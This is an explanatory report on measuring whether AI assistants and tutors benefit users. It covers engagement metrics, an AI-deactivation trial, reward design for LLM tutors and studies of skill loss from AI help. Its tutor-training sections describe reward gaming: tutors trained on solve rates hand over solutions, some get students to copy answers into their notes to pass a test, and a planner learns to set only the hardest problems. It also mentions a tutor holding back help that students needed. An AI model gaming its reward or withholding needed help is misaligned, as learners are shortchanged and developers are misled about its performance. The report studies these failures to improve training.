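Good help can also reduce visits. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes researchers who had judged an assistant for older adults by how often people interacted with it. One participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it *just work?*" The researchers realised that someone who got all the information without asking had been well served, even though that person would count as having low engagement under their measure.

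A product sometimes helps a user most by not drawing them in. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, consider a student who is putting off revising for an exam. If nothing on the platform is worth as much to the student as revising, the platform should recommend only items with little temptation, or none at all. Someone with a free evening who would otherwise scroll through something worse should get recommendations attractive enough to make them stay. The platform therefore has to know what the user would do instead, which a return visit does not show.

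Good help can raise or lower the number of visits, depending on what the user needs. The next table uses invented numbers for the shop owner over a year. In its last two rows, she trusts the chatbot with other questions only if it has permanently fixed her monthly fault.

| What the owner needs | Visits after good help | Visits after poor help |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a new question every week | 52 | 3, after which she goes elsewhere |
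| A repair for one monthly fault | 1 | 12 |
| The same repair, and answers to 6 other questions | 7 | 12 |
| The same repair, and answers to 20 other questions | 21 | 12 |

A lasting repair removes 11 visits, so it raises the total only if the trust it earns leads to more than 11 new questions. Return visits are a fair sign that users were helped when those users have varied, recurring needs, can tell whether an answer worked, and can easily go elsewhere. A restaurant owner who needs a new menu translated every week meets these conditions, so if she keeps coming back, the translations are probably good.

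When a user has a single need that the chatbot could meet permanently, return visits for that need count against the chatbot. A developer who rewards them will favor temporary fixes over lasting ones. During a course of treatment, a return visit can count for or against the chatbot depending on when it happens. A user of Ash may have to return in the third week for the support to work, but someone who still needs it in the third year may not have been helped.

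Actual usage figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on an assistant for policy and development research. It treats use over several sessions as a sign of satisfaction, and 73.4% of users had only one session. But a researcher with one report to write may have needed only one. In a pop-up survey of 100 people, 72% were satisfied and would recommend the tool, though the survey may have reached mostly regular users, so the figures do not show how many satisfied people never returned.

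A chatbot company can do better than counting visits because it has a written record of what each one was about. It could distinguish users who return with a new question from those who return with the same problem. This would correct for visits caused by unsolved problems, with some loss of privacy, but it would not show whether users return out of habit or because they lack alternatives.

### What happened when daily users stopped

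These objections all concern why users might come back. An experiment can test more directly whether a product helps the people who use it every day by taking it away from them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this with 625 American ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 sites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

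Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. Only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Judged by retention, ChatGPT was succeeding with these users.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the abstention ended, the gap was 0.16. People in the fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they had asked relatives, friends or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe. The experiment found no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

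Loneliness fell most among people with the oldest ChatGPT accounts, while minutes of daily use made no difference. A company that equated retention with benefit would have expected these users to improve the most. But the researchers could not assign account age at random, so something else about early adopters may explain the pattern.

These small effects show that people can come back every day to a product with a downside that neither they nor the company notices, but not that ChatGPT left people worse off overall. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe to avoid the trouble of asking a sister may not count the conversation that would have followed. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, this amounts to setting *W* too low. A session with product A is worth +6 if the user's time is worth 1 per item. If her time is worth 2, the same session is worth −4, but she will keep returning because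 even her reflective judgement uses the wrong number.

Weaker evidence on companion chatbots supports the same conclusion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. Participants also chose how much to use the app, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have used it more.

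The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also has weaknesses. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the fourteen-day group, although a reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results. About a fifth of those who finished in the fourteen-day group did not fully abstain from AI. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded people who valued it at more than that and may have excluded those it helps most. OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation but had no role in the design or analysis.

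The study did not measure the quality of people's work, which is its largest gap for anyone weighing benefits against drawbacks. Participants spent about as long working without AI as with it, but they may have got less done or done it worse. Two weeks after the abstention ended, the fourteen-day group felt more competent than the others, but the study did not test whether they had become more skilled.

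## What training AI tutors shows about horizons

Tutoring makes it easier to test whether people have become more skilled. A maths tutor is supposed to leave the pupil able to solve problems alone, and a developer can check this by giving the pupil one to solve. Researchers have trained tutor models to raise a pupil's success on the next answer, on the problem under discussion, or on a new problem after the lesson. The tutors' behaviour shows what training on each horizon and measure encourages.

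Most of this training uses a language model as a simulated student, because reinforcement learning needs more lessons than real pupils could take. Macina and colleagues, whose tutor stopped gradually withdrawing support, used about 25,600 conversations in a typical training run.

### Rewarding the next answer

The shortest horizon ends with the pupil's next message. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, took maths lessons in which people had taught a simulated pupil. At many points in these lessons they collected four possible tutor replies, one from the human and three from language models. One model predicted the chance that the pupil would answer the tutor's next question correctly. Another, GPT-4o, graded the reply on good teaching practice, such as identifying the mistake and withholding the answer.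 The two results combined into one score:

$$s=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)r$$

Here *y* is the predicted chance of a correct answer, *r* is the teaching grade on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on correctness, normally 0.5. When two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, the researchers trained the tutor to prefer the higher-scoring one. The predicted chance of a correct answer averaged 0.65 for the trained tutor's questions and 0.49 for GPT-4o's, and the two had similar teaching grades.

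In one lesson, for example, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the pupil has mistaken her revenue of $60 a dozen for profit. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the pupil to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 is. Both replies got full marks for teaching, but the predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained tutor's. The formula therefore gives the trained tutor's easier question the higher score, 0.92 compared with 0.795.

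Scarlatos and colleagues report that the tutor raised predicted correctness mainly by setting smaller, more manageable tasks. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, and most of the tasks asked for more than simple arithmetic. But a small step raises the prediction just as much when the pupil is ready to attempt the whole problem. In the experiment on volumes, practising one shape at a time likewise produced more right answers during the lesson. Neither part of the tutor's score measures whether the pupil could later find the steps without help.

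The predictions are uncertain. Two people ranked the replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, and their rankings agreed little better than chance. No real pupils took part, and the researchers leave longer-term outcomes to future work.

### Rewarding success on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, moved the reward to the end of the conversation. The simulated student then tries the problem several more times with the whole conversation still in view. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate, *r*_sol. Other language models judge whether the tutor taught well or gave the solution away, and the reward is

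$$r=r_{\text{sol}}+(r_{\text{ped}}-1)\lambda$$

The teaching term, *r*_ped, is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise, so a rejected conversation loses λ. In an invented example, telling the student the answer produces a solve rate of 0.9 and guiding the student produces 0.6. With no penalty, telling earns more. If the judges reject telling and accept guiding, then with λ at 0.75, telling earns 0.15 and guiding still earns 0.6. Any λ above 0.3 is enough to make guiding earn more, but the developer would have to find that out by trial.

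The results for a small tutor model follow the same pattern:

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training on success alone tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution. The penalty reversed this but lowered the solve rate. Some of that lost success was probably copying, which the solve rate doesn't distinguish from understanding. A developer therefore can't tell from these figures how much the penalty reduced learning, if at all.

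Too much restraint also limits learning, as the assistance dilemma predicts. In the same test, a version of Google's tutoring model LearnLM gave away the solution in under 1% of conversations, but the student's solve rate rose by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that the model may hold back even when a student needs more direct help.

Extending the reward to the whole conversation didn't stop the tutor from giving away the answer, because the student could still see the answer when it took the final test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues accept that a real measure of learning would be a delayed test on new problems.

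### Testing the student without the tutor's words

Some of the same researchers then changed the test. Their training method, EDUARDO, which Macina and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps the one-problem lesson but measures its result differently:

1. The simulated student tries a test problem 16 times before the lesson, to establish how often it succeeds without help.
2. The tutor teaches a different problem that has the same solution method. If the lesson is about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might ask for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034.
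3. After the lesson, a program replaces everything the tutor said with the word "(hidden)". The student keeps only its own messages, like a pupil who may take their own notes into an exam.
4. The student tries the test problem another 16 times.

The learning gain compares the share of correct attempts before the lesson, *p*_pre, with the share afterwards, *p*_post:

$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}}$$

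The simulated student solved the 34,034 problem in 3 of 16 attempts before any lesson. Suppose it solves the problem in 9 of 16 attempts afterward. That is 6 more correct attempts out of a possible 13, so the learning gain is 6/13, or about 0.46. Dividing by the room for improvement lets a lesson on a hard problem score as high as one on an easy problem. If the student does worse after the lesson, the method uses the plain difference instead.

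Under this test, an answer the tutor states is worthless unless the student writes it down, and even then it is the answer to the wrong problem. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked them to repeat it, which put the tutor's words into the student's notes.

The researchers therefore added two pass-or-fail checks, which they call gates. A judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the tutor made or overlooked any mathematical errors, and whether it handed over the solution. A tutor fails the second check even for naming the key method before the student has attempted anything, including when it phrases the method as a question. A lesson that fails either check receives a reward of −0.2, however much the student improved. A lesson that passes both receives a reward equal to the student's learning gain, with a deduction if the tutor's messages or private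 reasoning run too long.

### Why a learning reward did not stop the tutor from telling

Macina and colleagues trained their smallest tutor, a four-billion-parameter model, with one part of the method missing at a time to find out what each part contributed. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model rated the tutor's reply higher than the reply a human teacher gave at the same point in a lesson.

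| Version of the training | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The 13% figure is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student blank, and so couldn't reveal the solution. The most important comparison is between the first two rows. The learning gains are almost the same, with a difference well within the margin of error, but the tutor without the gates gave away the solution about twice as often.

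The new test removed the advantage of telling the student the solution without making it a disadvantage. The simulated student did about as well on the test whether it had worked out the earlier solution or copied it, so a reward for learning did not, on its own, distinguish teaching from telling. The paper says the tutor kept its habit of telling because training did not penalize it.

This is a problem for people who would rely on a better outcome measure. They recommend something close to an unaided test on a new problem, and the tutor still needed a separate judgement of its conduct. But the better measure made that judgement easier to apply. In the earlier method, the size of the penalty mattered because it had to outweigh the reward for telling. With EDUARDO, the researchers used the same gates and the same −0.2 for tutors of four sizes. The gates did not work equally well for all of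 them. The largest tutor handed over the solution in 9% of lessons both before and after training.

The result may also reflect a flaw in the simulated student. People tend to remember an answer better when they work it out than when they read it, so a test on human pupils might show a difference between telling and teaching that the simulated student does not. The comparison also uses only one training run per version, at one model size. It indicates what each part of the method does, but other runs could give somewhat different figures.

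### What a one-problem lesson leaves out

EDUARDO never rewards a tutor for using a particular teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's technique show which techniques helped it earn reward. Macina and colleagues looked for these changes using TutorMoments, a benchmark that Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, built from transcripts of real tutoring. Experienced teachers marked moments in the transcripts where the tutor faced an important choice. The AI tutor takes over from the human tutor at that moment and continues with a simulated student. A judge model then sorts the AI tutor's actions into 13 types.

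Here are four of them for the largest tutor, as shares of all its actions:

| Action | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |

The gates account for much of the fall in explaining and supplying answers. Training also more than doubled how often the tutor asked students to justify their answers, though no rule told it to. A student who justifies an answer writes down reasoning that will still be visible during the test, so the benefit comes within the same lesson.

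The benchmark measures support fading through requests for independent work, which fell to 0.0%. Macina and colleagues attribute the drop to the horizon, since each training lesson covered one problem and ended with its test.

An invented example shows how a short horizon can hide the benefit of gradually withdrawing help. A pupil works through five similar problems, with a test after each. One tutor gives full guidance throughout and produces a learning gain of 0.25 each time. Another starts withdrawing help at the second problem, with gains of 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45.

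| Problems counted | Total gain with full guidance | Total gain with support fading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.45 |

If the developer scores each lesson separately, the tutor that withdraws help gets 0.20 for the second lesson and the one that doesn't gets 0.25. Training then discourages withdrawing help, even though doing so would have left the pupil more capable. The measure stays the same and only the number of problems changes, so the loss comes from the horizon alone. EDUARDO's result is therefore good evidence for long horizons.

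But the 0.0% may overstate the loss. Each replay in TutorMoments lasts five messages, three of them from the tutor, and is designed to stay on the current material. The tutor therefore has few chances to ask for independent work, though the same model did ask for some before training.

A developer can also ask for rigour in the tutor's instructions. TutorMoments scores how often a tutor makes a task more demanding when the pupil is ready, for example by setting independent practice on similar problems. When simply told to tutor well, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 and the largest EDUARDO tutor 0.44. When the instructions explained what the benchmark rewards, the scores rose to 0.92 and 0.67. Instructions can therefore make up for some gaps in training, at least in a short exchange where the tutor knows the marking scheme, but the tutor can't learn from them whether a particular pupil will be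 ready to work alone next week.

Adding more problems to each lesson would not be enough to restore support fading, because the simulated student is a fixed model that retains nothing beyond the current conversation. It cannot grow in confidence over a month, forget a method over the holidays, or come to rely on its tutor. Training over a longer horizon would require a simulated student that changes in these ways as real students do.

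The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) calls the need for a believable simulated student the most overlooked problem in the field. *StudentSim* (2026) reports some progress in chess. It trained a model to imitate students, then used that model to train a tutor. In a study with people, this tutor did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. But the reward depended on the student's revised move right after the tutor's advice, so the horizon was still very short.

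EDUARDO's training used only mathematics and a single simulated student. Macina and colleagues warn that a tutor could adapt too closely to that student's mistakes. They tested their tutors on other simulated students and on recorded lessons, which reduces this worry, but they did not measure whether any human learned more.

### Planning a course for real students

A trial in Taipei did measure that, over a much longer period. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python programming course in ten high schools. They enrolled 1,047 students and analysed 770, excluding, among others, those who dropped out or whom the organisers suspected of cheating. All the students had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which refused to give answers to anyone who had not made an effort. The only planned difference was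 the order of the practice problems. One group followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. In the other group, a program chose each student's next problem.

A chatbot that waits for questions depends on students to know what to ask. "Students usually don't know what they don't know," Chung told The Hechinger Report. The program therefore tries to work out what each student knows from how much effort the problems take. Its model of learning is

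$$E_{t+1}=c+(E_t-c)\,e^{-\tau(1.2+a)}$$

*E*ₜ is the number of serious attempts the student would need on a standard problem after practising on *t* problems. It falls towards *c*, the number still needed after long practice. τ is the student's learning speed, and *a* is the difficulty of the problem just solved, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. The model assumes that harder problems teach more.

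For example, two students might both start out needing 6 attempts and eventually need only 2. The faster one has a τ of 0.5 and the slower one 0.2. After one easy problem, the faster student needs about 4.2 attempts and the slower one about 5.1. The designers consider a medium problem suitable once no more than 60% of the initial 4-attempt gap remains. The faster student gets there after one easy problem, with 55% left, and the slower one after three, with 49% left. A fixed sequence would therefore introduce the medium problem too late for the faster student or too early for the slower one.

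The program cannot observe any of these quantities, so it estimates them and plans as follows:

1. It starts with a collection of possible students, each with their own starting level, final level and learning speed, taken from past data. It gives each one a weight, using the real student's survey answers, earlier work and conversations with the chatbot.
2. When the student solves a problem, a language model counts the serious attempts and ignores those that only corrected a typo or changed the layout.
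3. The program gives more weight to the possible students who would have needed about that many attempts.
4. For each of the four difficulty levels, it simulates the next ten problems 50 times. It chooses the level with the highest average total score, without discounting later problems, and plans again after the next solution.

The score in the last step is 1 if the problem's difficulty suits the student's estimated skill, and 0.25 less for every level by which the problem is too easy or too hard. Chung and colleagues chose this measure because research on teaching suggests that people learn well from problems slightly beyond what they can already do. They set the pace of progress by hand, using a pilot course. The program therefore aimed for a good match over the next ten problems, and the researchers used the exam only to check whether this had helped.

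Even planning over those ten problems may matter less than it seems to. In simulations based on ten students from the pilot, the full method scored an average of 0.942 out of 1, a version that considered only the next problem scored 0.931, and a fixed sequence scored 0.578. Planning ahead therefore added little to the large gain from adapting to the student. The simulations assumed the learning model was correct and measured only how well the problems matched the student, so they cannot show whether planning ahead improved the exam results.

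Even a sensible score needs checking. When the team trained a standard reinforcement-learning program to raise the same score, it learned to set the hardest problems every time. The team had to extend the penalty for starting too hard before the program behaved reasonably.

### What the exam showed

The students took the final exam on paper, with no digital devices. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher after the researchers adjusted for differences in background. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. By some estimates, a gain of 0.15 corresponds to six to nine months of schooling, although Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that a precise conversion is hard.

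The size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error is 0.067, so the data are compatible with effects from about 0.02 to 0.28. By Lehr's rule of thumb, a trial needs about 710 people per group to detect an effect of this size, but this one analysed only 770 in total. Trials that small tend to overstate the effects they detect.

In the same trial, the researchers also randomly assigned students to versions of the chatbot with different teaching instructions, all of which told it to withhold direct answers. These differences had no meaningful effect on exam scores or engagement. Within those limits, what the chatbot said about a problem seems to have mattered less than which problem came next. Choosing the next problem is a decision about the whole course, which a tutor trained on one problem at a time never has to make.

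The trial shows that a system can improve a result five months away by pursuing a nearer goal, if its designers choose that goal well. It does not show that training a chatbot's replies on exam results five months later would work. Supporters of short horizons could reasonably cite the trial, since nobody rewarded the program for what happened to its students in June.

The study also complicates the contrast between engagement and learning. Students with the adaptive sequence completed about the same number of problems as the others, but they spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues estimated that this extra engagement accounted for essentially all of the exam gain. They don't treat this as proof that engagement caused the gain, because they randomly assigned the sequences but not the effort. A student who became more interested in programming for some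 other reason might have both worked longer and scored higher.

If the estimate is right, a developer who judged the two sequences by time spent on the platform would have picked the better one. Return visits and long sessions seem like poor evidence of benefit when a user could be stuck or unable to stop. But in Taipei, students could not move on until they had solved the current problem, and a certificate depended on the exam, so extra minutes were more likely to be spent practicing. Conversations with the chatbot also improved, with students asking for explanations more often and answers less often.

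Rewarding the program for time spent would still have been risky, because it could have kept students on the platform longer by choosing confusing problems or problems far above their level. Time on the platform would have gone up just as it did with well-matched problems, and only the exam would have shown the difference.

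## How assistance affects what people can later do alone

A developer who wants to reward lasting skill has to decide when to test for it. The best time depends on how soon an assistant's effect appears, how large it is, and whether it is a gain or a loss. Several research teams have studied this effect by letting people work with an assistant and then testing them without it, after delays of a few minutes to two years.

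Most of these studies compare people who had an assistant with people who worked alone. If the assisted group does worse on the test, it has usually learned less rather than lost something it already knew. Trattner (2026) warns against confusing the two in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*.

### Losses within a single session

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty maths classes at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems and then took a closed-book exam on similar ones.

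Only the practice differed between classes. Some had just their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, whose hidden instructions contained the correct solution and common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the results as scores out of 1:

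| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by practice scores would have picked GPT Tutor, which was also better for the exam. But practice scores would also have made GPT Base look better than no chatbot, and made GPT Tutor look very helpful for learning, even though pupils learned no more with it than from their books.

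When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes sharply lowered practice scores but had much less effect on scores for the matching exam questions, so the researchers think the main problem was that pupils used it as a "crutch". Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

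Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor was given the solutions and offered students hints instead of revealing them. Together, these two changes removed most of the harm, but the trial does not show how much the hints contributed.

Liu and colleagues gave their assistant, GPT-5, the solution to every problem to keep it from giving wrong answers. In their first experiment, 354 adults worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had the assistant for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. It solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for people who worked alone throughout.

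Part of that gap may come from whom the team excluded. It dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with the assistant could pass by copying. It dropped 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, so the group that worked alone probably lost more of its weakest members.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems beforehand. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), about a third of its earlier size. People who had used the assistant skipped 10% of the final problems, compared with 7% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension with about 200 more people, the team reports that assistance also reduced unaided performance.

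### New skills at work and in puzzles

Professionals can also learn less when an assistant does the work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had an assistant that could write the complete solution.

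The assisted programmers scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI right after the tasks, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. They were also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. With only 26 people in each group, the result is compatible with a loss of about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

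Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help. Their 124 participants solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone before and after 20 minutes of practice. During practice, one group had no help, while two other groups could pay to learn the position of one object, at a lower price in one group than in the other.

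All three groups got better at the puzzles. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The evidence for a difference in improvement is weak, since the gap between no help and cheap help passes only a lenient statistical test. The three groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none.

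### Gains from an ordinary chatbot

Unrestricted access to a chatbot can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, with ChatGPT already open on the computer, and the rest could not use AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without help, and another about a week later.

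Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than those who could not, who averaged 56.3%. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, or about a third of a question. A week later the lead was 5.1 points, about 76% of the original gain. Only 68% of the students who could use AI did so. If being allowed to use it had no effect on the rest, the users gained about 10 points on the first test.

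The result may differ from the one in Turkey because the chatbot took over a different part of the work. The Turkish pupils could have it solve problems for them, which was the skill the exam tested. The undergraduates who were allowed AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching, and their test covered facts and concepts they could learn by reading. This doesn't explain why they also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without help a week later, despite having spent less time writing.

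Other studies have found neither a gain nor a loss in skill. Trattner cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which assistance improved people's decisions while they had it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied a much longer period of use. For two years, randomly chosen students in 18 middle schools in Tennessee used Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in their daily remedial maths sessions. The platform came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students instead of giving answers. Maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year.

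The AI tutor seems to have added little to these gains. They resemble those from Khan Academy practice without AI, and students seldom used the tutor. Almost all students tried it, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested questions. The trial is therefore better evidence of the value of regular practice than of what happens when students work closely with an AI tutor.

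### Thirty months in Chinese schools

The longest follow-up is in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which used 30 months of records on 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in a county in central China. In June 2025, the students reported when they had first used generative AI. The share who had used it rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80%.

Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. But they scored 20% lower on monthly closed-book exams. Losses reached 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance exam, but only among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier.

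Nobody assigned AI to these students, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have done without it. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead, because the two groups might have differed from the start. Comparing users with their own earlier scores could mislead too, because the exams might have become harder for everyone. A difference-in-differences design combines the two comparisons:

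$$\text{effect}=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}})$$

*A* is the average score of students who adopted AI, and *N* is the average over the same months for students who never did. Suppose *A* falls from 100 to 84 while *N* rises from 99 to 103. Adopters lost 16 points when they would have been expected to gain 4, so the estimated effect is −20 points. The researchers made this comparison separately for students who started in different months, then averaged the results.

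The design assumes that without AI, the adopters' scores would have changed by as much as the others' did. This assumption, called parallel trends, fails if something else affected the adopters' scores at about the time they took up AI. For example, a student who loses interest in school might start copying his homework from a chatbot and also stop listening in class, and the calculation would count the effect of both on his scores as an effect of AI.

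Strömberg and colleagues offer good evidence against the idea that sudden losses of interest explain the fall in monthly exam scores. Before adopting AI, users had almost the same scores as non-users and followed the same trend. If such losses of interest often made scores fall by 20% within six months, some non-users should have had the same fall, especially in the early years when few students used AI, but only five did.

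Other weaknesses remain:

- Students had to remember when they started. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each AI tool, but the researchers could not confirm that they did. A student who registered months before using the tool seriously would make the harm seem to build more slowly than it really did.
- The comparison group may have been affected as well. Teachers might set easier exams when many pupils struggle, or pupils with more free time might distract their classmates. The researchers looked for such effects and found none.
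- Each student took an entrance exam only once or twice, so the researchers could not check for parallel trends in those scores. AI use also stayed low throughout 2023, which means that the two-year estimates rest on a small group of early adopters.

The losses are surprisingly large. The monthly average fell by 20%, or 1.4 standard deviations. Averaging over many subjects narrows the spread of scores, which makes the loss larger in standard deviations, but the loss in maths alone was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues note that the percentage is similar to the 17% in Turkey. In standard deviations, however, the Turkish loss was only about a quarter as large.

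The time students saved on homework was also only 5 to 6% of their weekly study time. The researchers suggest that students learn more per hour from homework than from other study, and that those who delegate their homework probably delegate other schoolwork too. Both explanations are plausible, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing kinds of problems instead of kinds of students. They used data from ALEKS, an online maths platform, where students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds but have to move points and lines on the screen to answer a graph problem. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems.

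On supervised tests over the same period, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. This would lower a student's chance of getting one right from 70% to about 64%. The plausible range for the fall in odds is wide, from 2% to 44%. The researchers could not see who had used AI, but a general decline in effort or teaching should have affected both kinds of problems.

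The same calculation for unsupervised tests showed an 85% rise in the odds, presumably because students used AI during the test. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for scores on unsupervised tests could therefore count a loss of skill as a gain, even if the tests took place long after the chatbot's help.

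### How long a reward would have to wait

The losses in Turkey and in the fraction experiments appeared within minutes of people losing access to the assistant. For a developer trying to detect this kind of harm, testing people without help matters more than waiting a long time.

An immediate test can still mislead, because it may pick up a temporary reaction. The people in the fraction experiments lost their assistant without warning, and some may have been annoyed or slow to readjust. Liu and colleagues did not retest them. The gains that Contractor and Reyes measured shrank by about a quarter in a week, and losses might shrink too.

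Some losses last for weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without an unrestricted chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower.

In China, monthly exam scores took six months to fall, partly because students were slow to learn how to use the tools. The time they spent on homework kept falling as they got better at having the tools do it. In Turkey, GPT Base already had each problem loaded, so pupils could ask for the answer at once. A chatbot that is easy to use from the first day may do harm sooner.

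The two-year delay on the entrance exams has a different cause. Monthly exams test recent lessons, while entrance exams cover several years of work, including lessons from before a student used AI. Suppose an exam gives equal weight to 36 months of lessons, and a student learns 20% less from each month after adopting AI:

| Months of AI use before the exam | Loss on that month's material | Loss on the whole exam |
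|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 12 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 24 | 20% | 13.3% |
| 36 | 20% | 20% |

In this example, the harm to learning is the same every month from the start, but it appears only gradually in exam results. The losses that Strömberg and colleagues estimated after two years are larger than 13.3%. They suggest that weak early learning may have made later lessons harder to follow, but their estimates are too uncertain to establish this.

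A developer may be able to detect a two-year loss well before the two years are up. Scores on the monthly exams had fallen by about the same amount after six months, and the subjects with the largest losses on one kind of exam tended to have the largest on the other. Monthly tests could serve as the early measure in a surrogate index, at least for schoolwork, but they would miss any harm that appears only when a student has to combine several years of material.

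Detecting small gains takes a long study and many people. By Lehr's rule of thumb, detecting a yearly gain of 0.07 standard deviations, about what Khan Academy and Khanmigo produced, would take roughly 3,300 people per group, and more if the developer assigned whole schools rather than individuals. Detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations, as in Turkey, would take about 400 per group.

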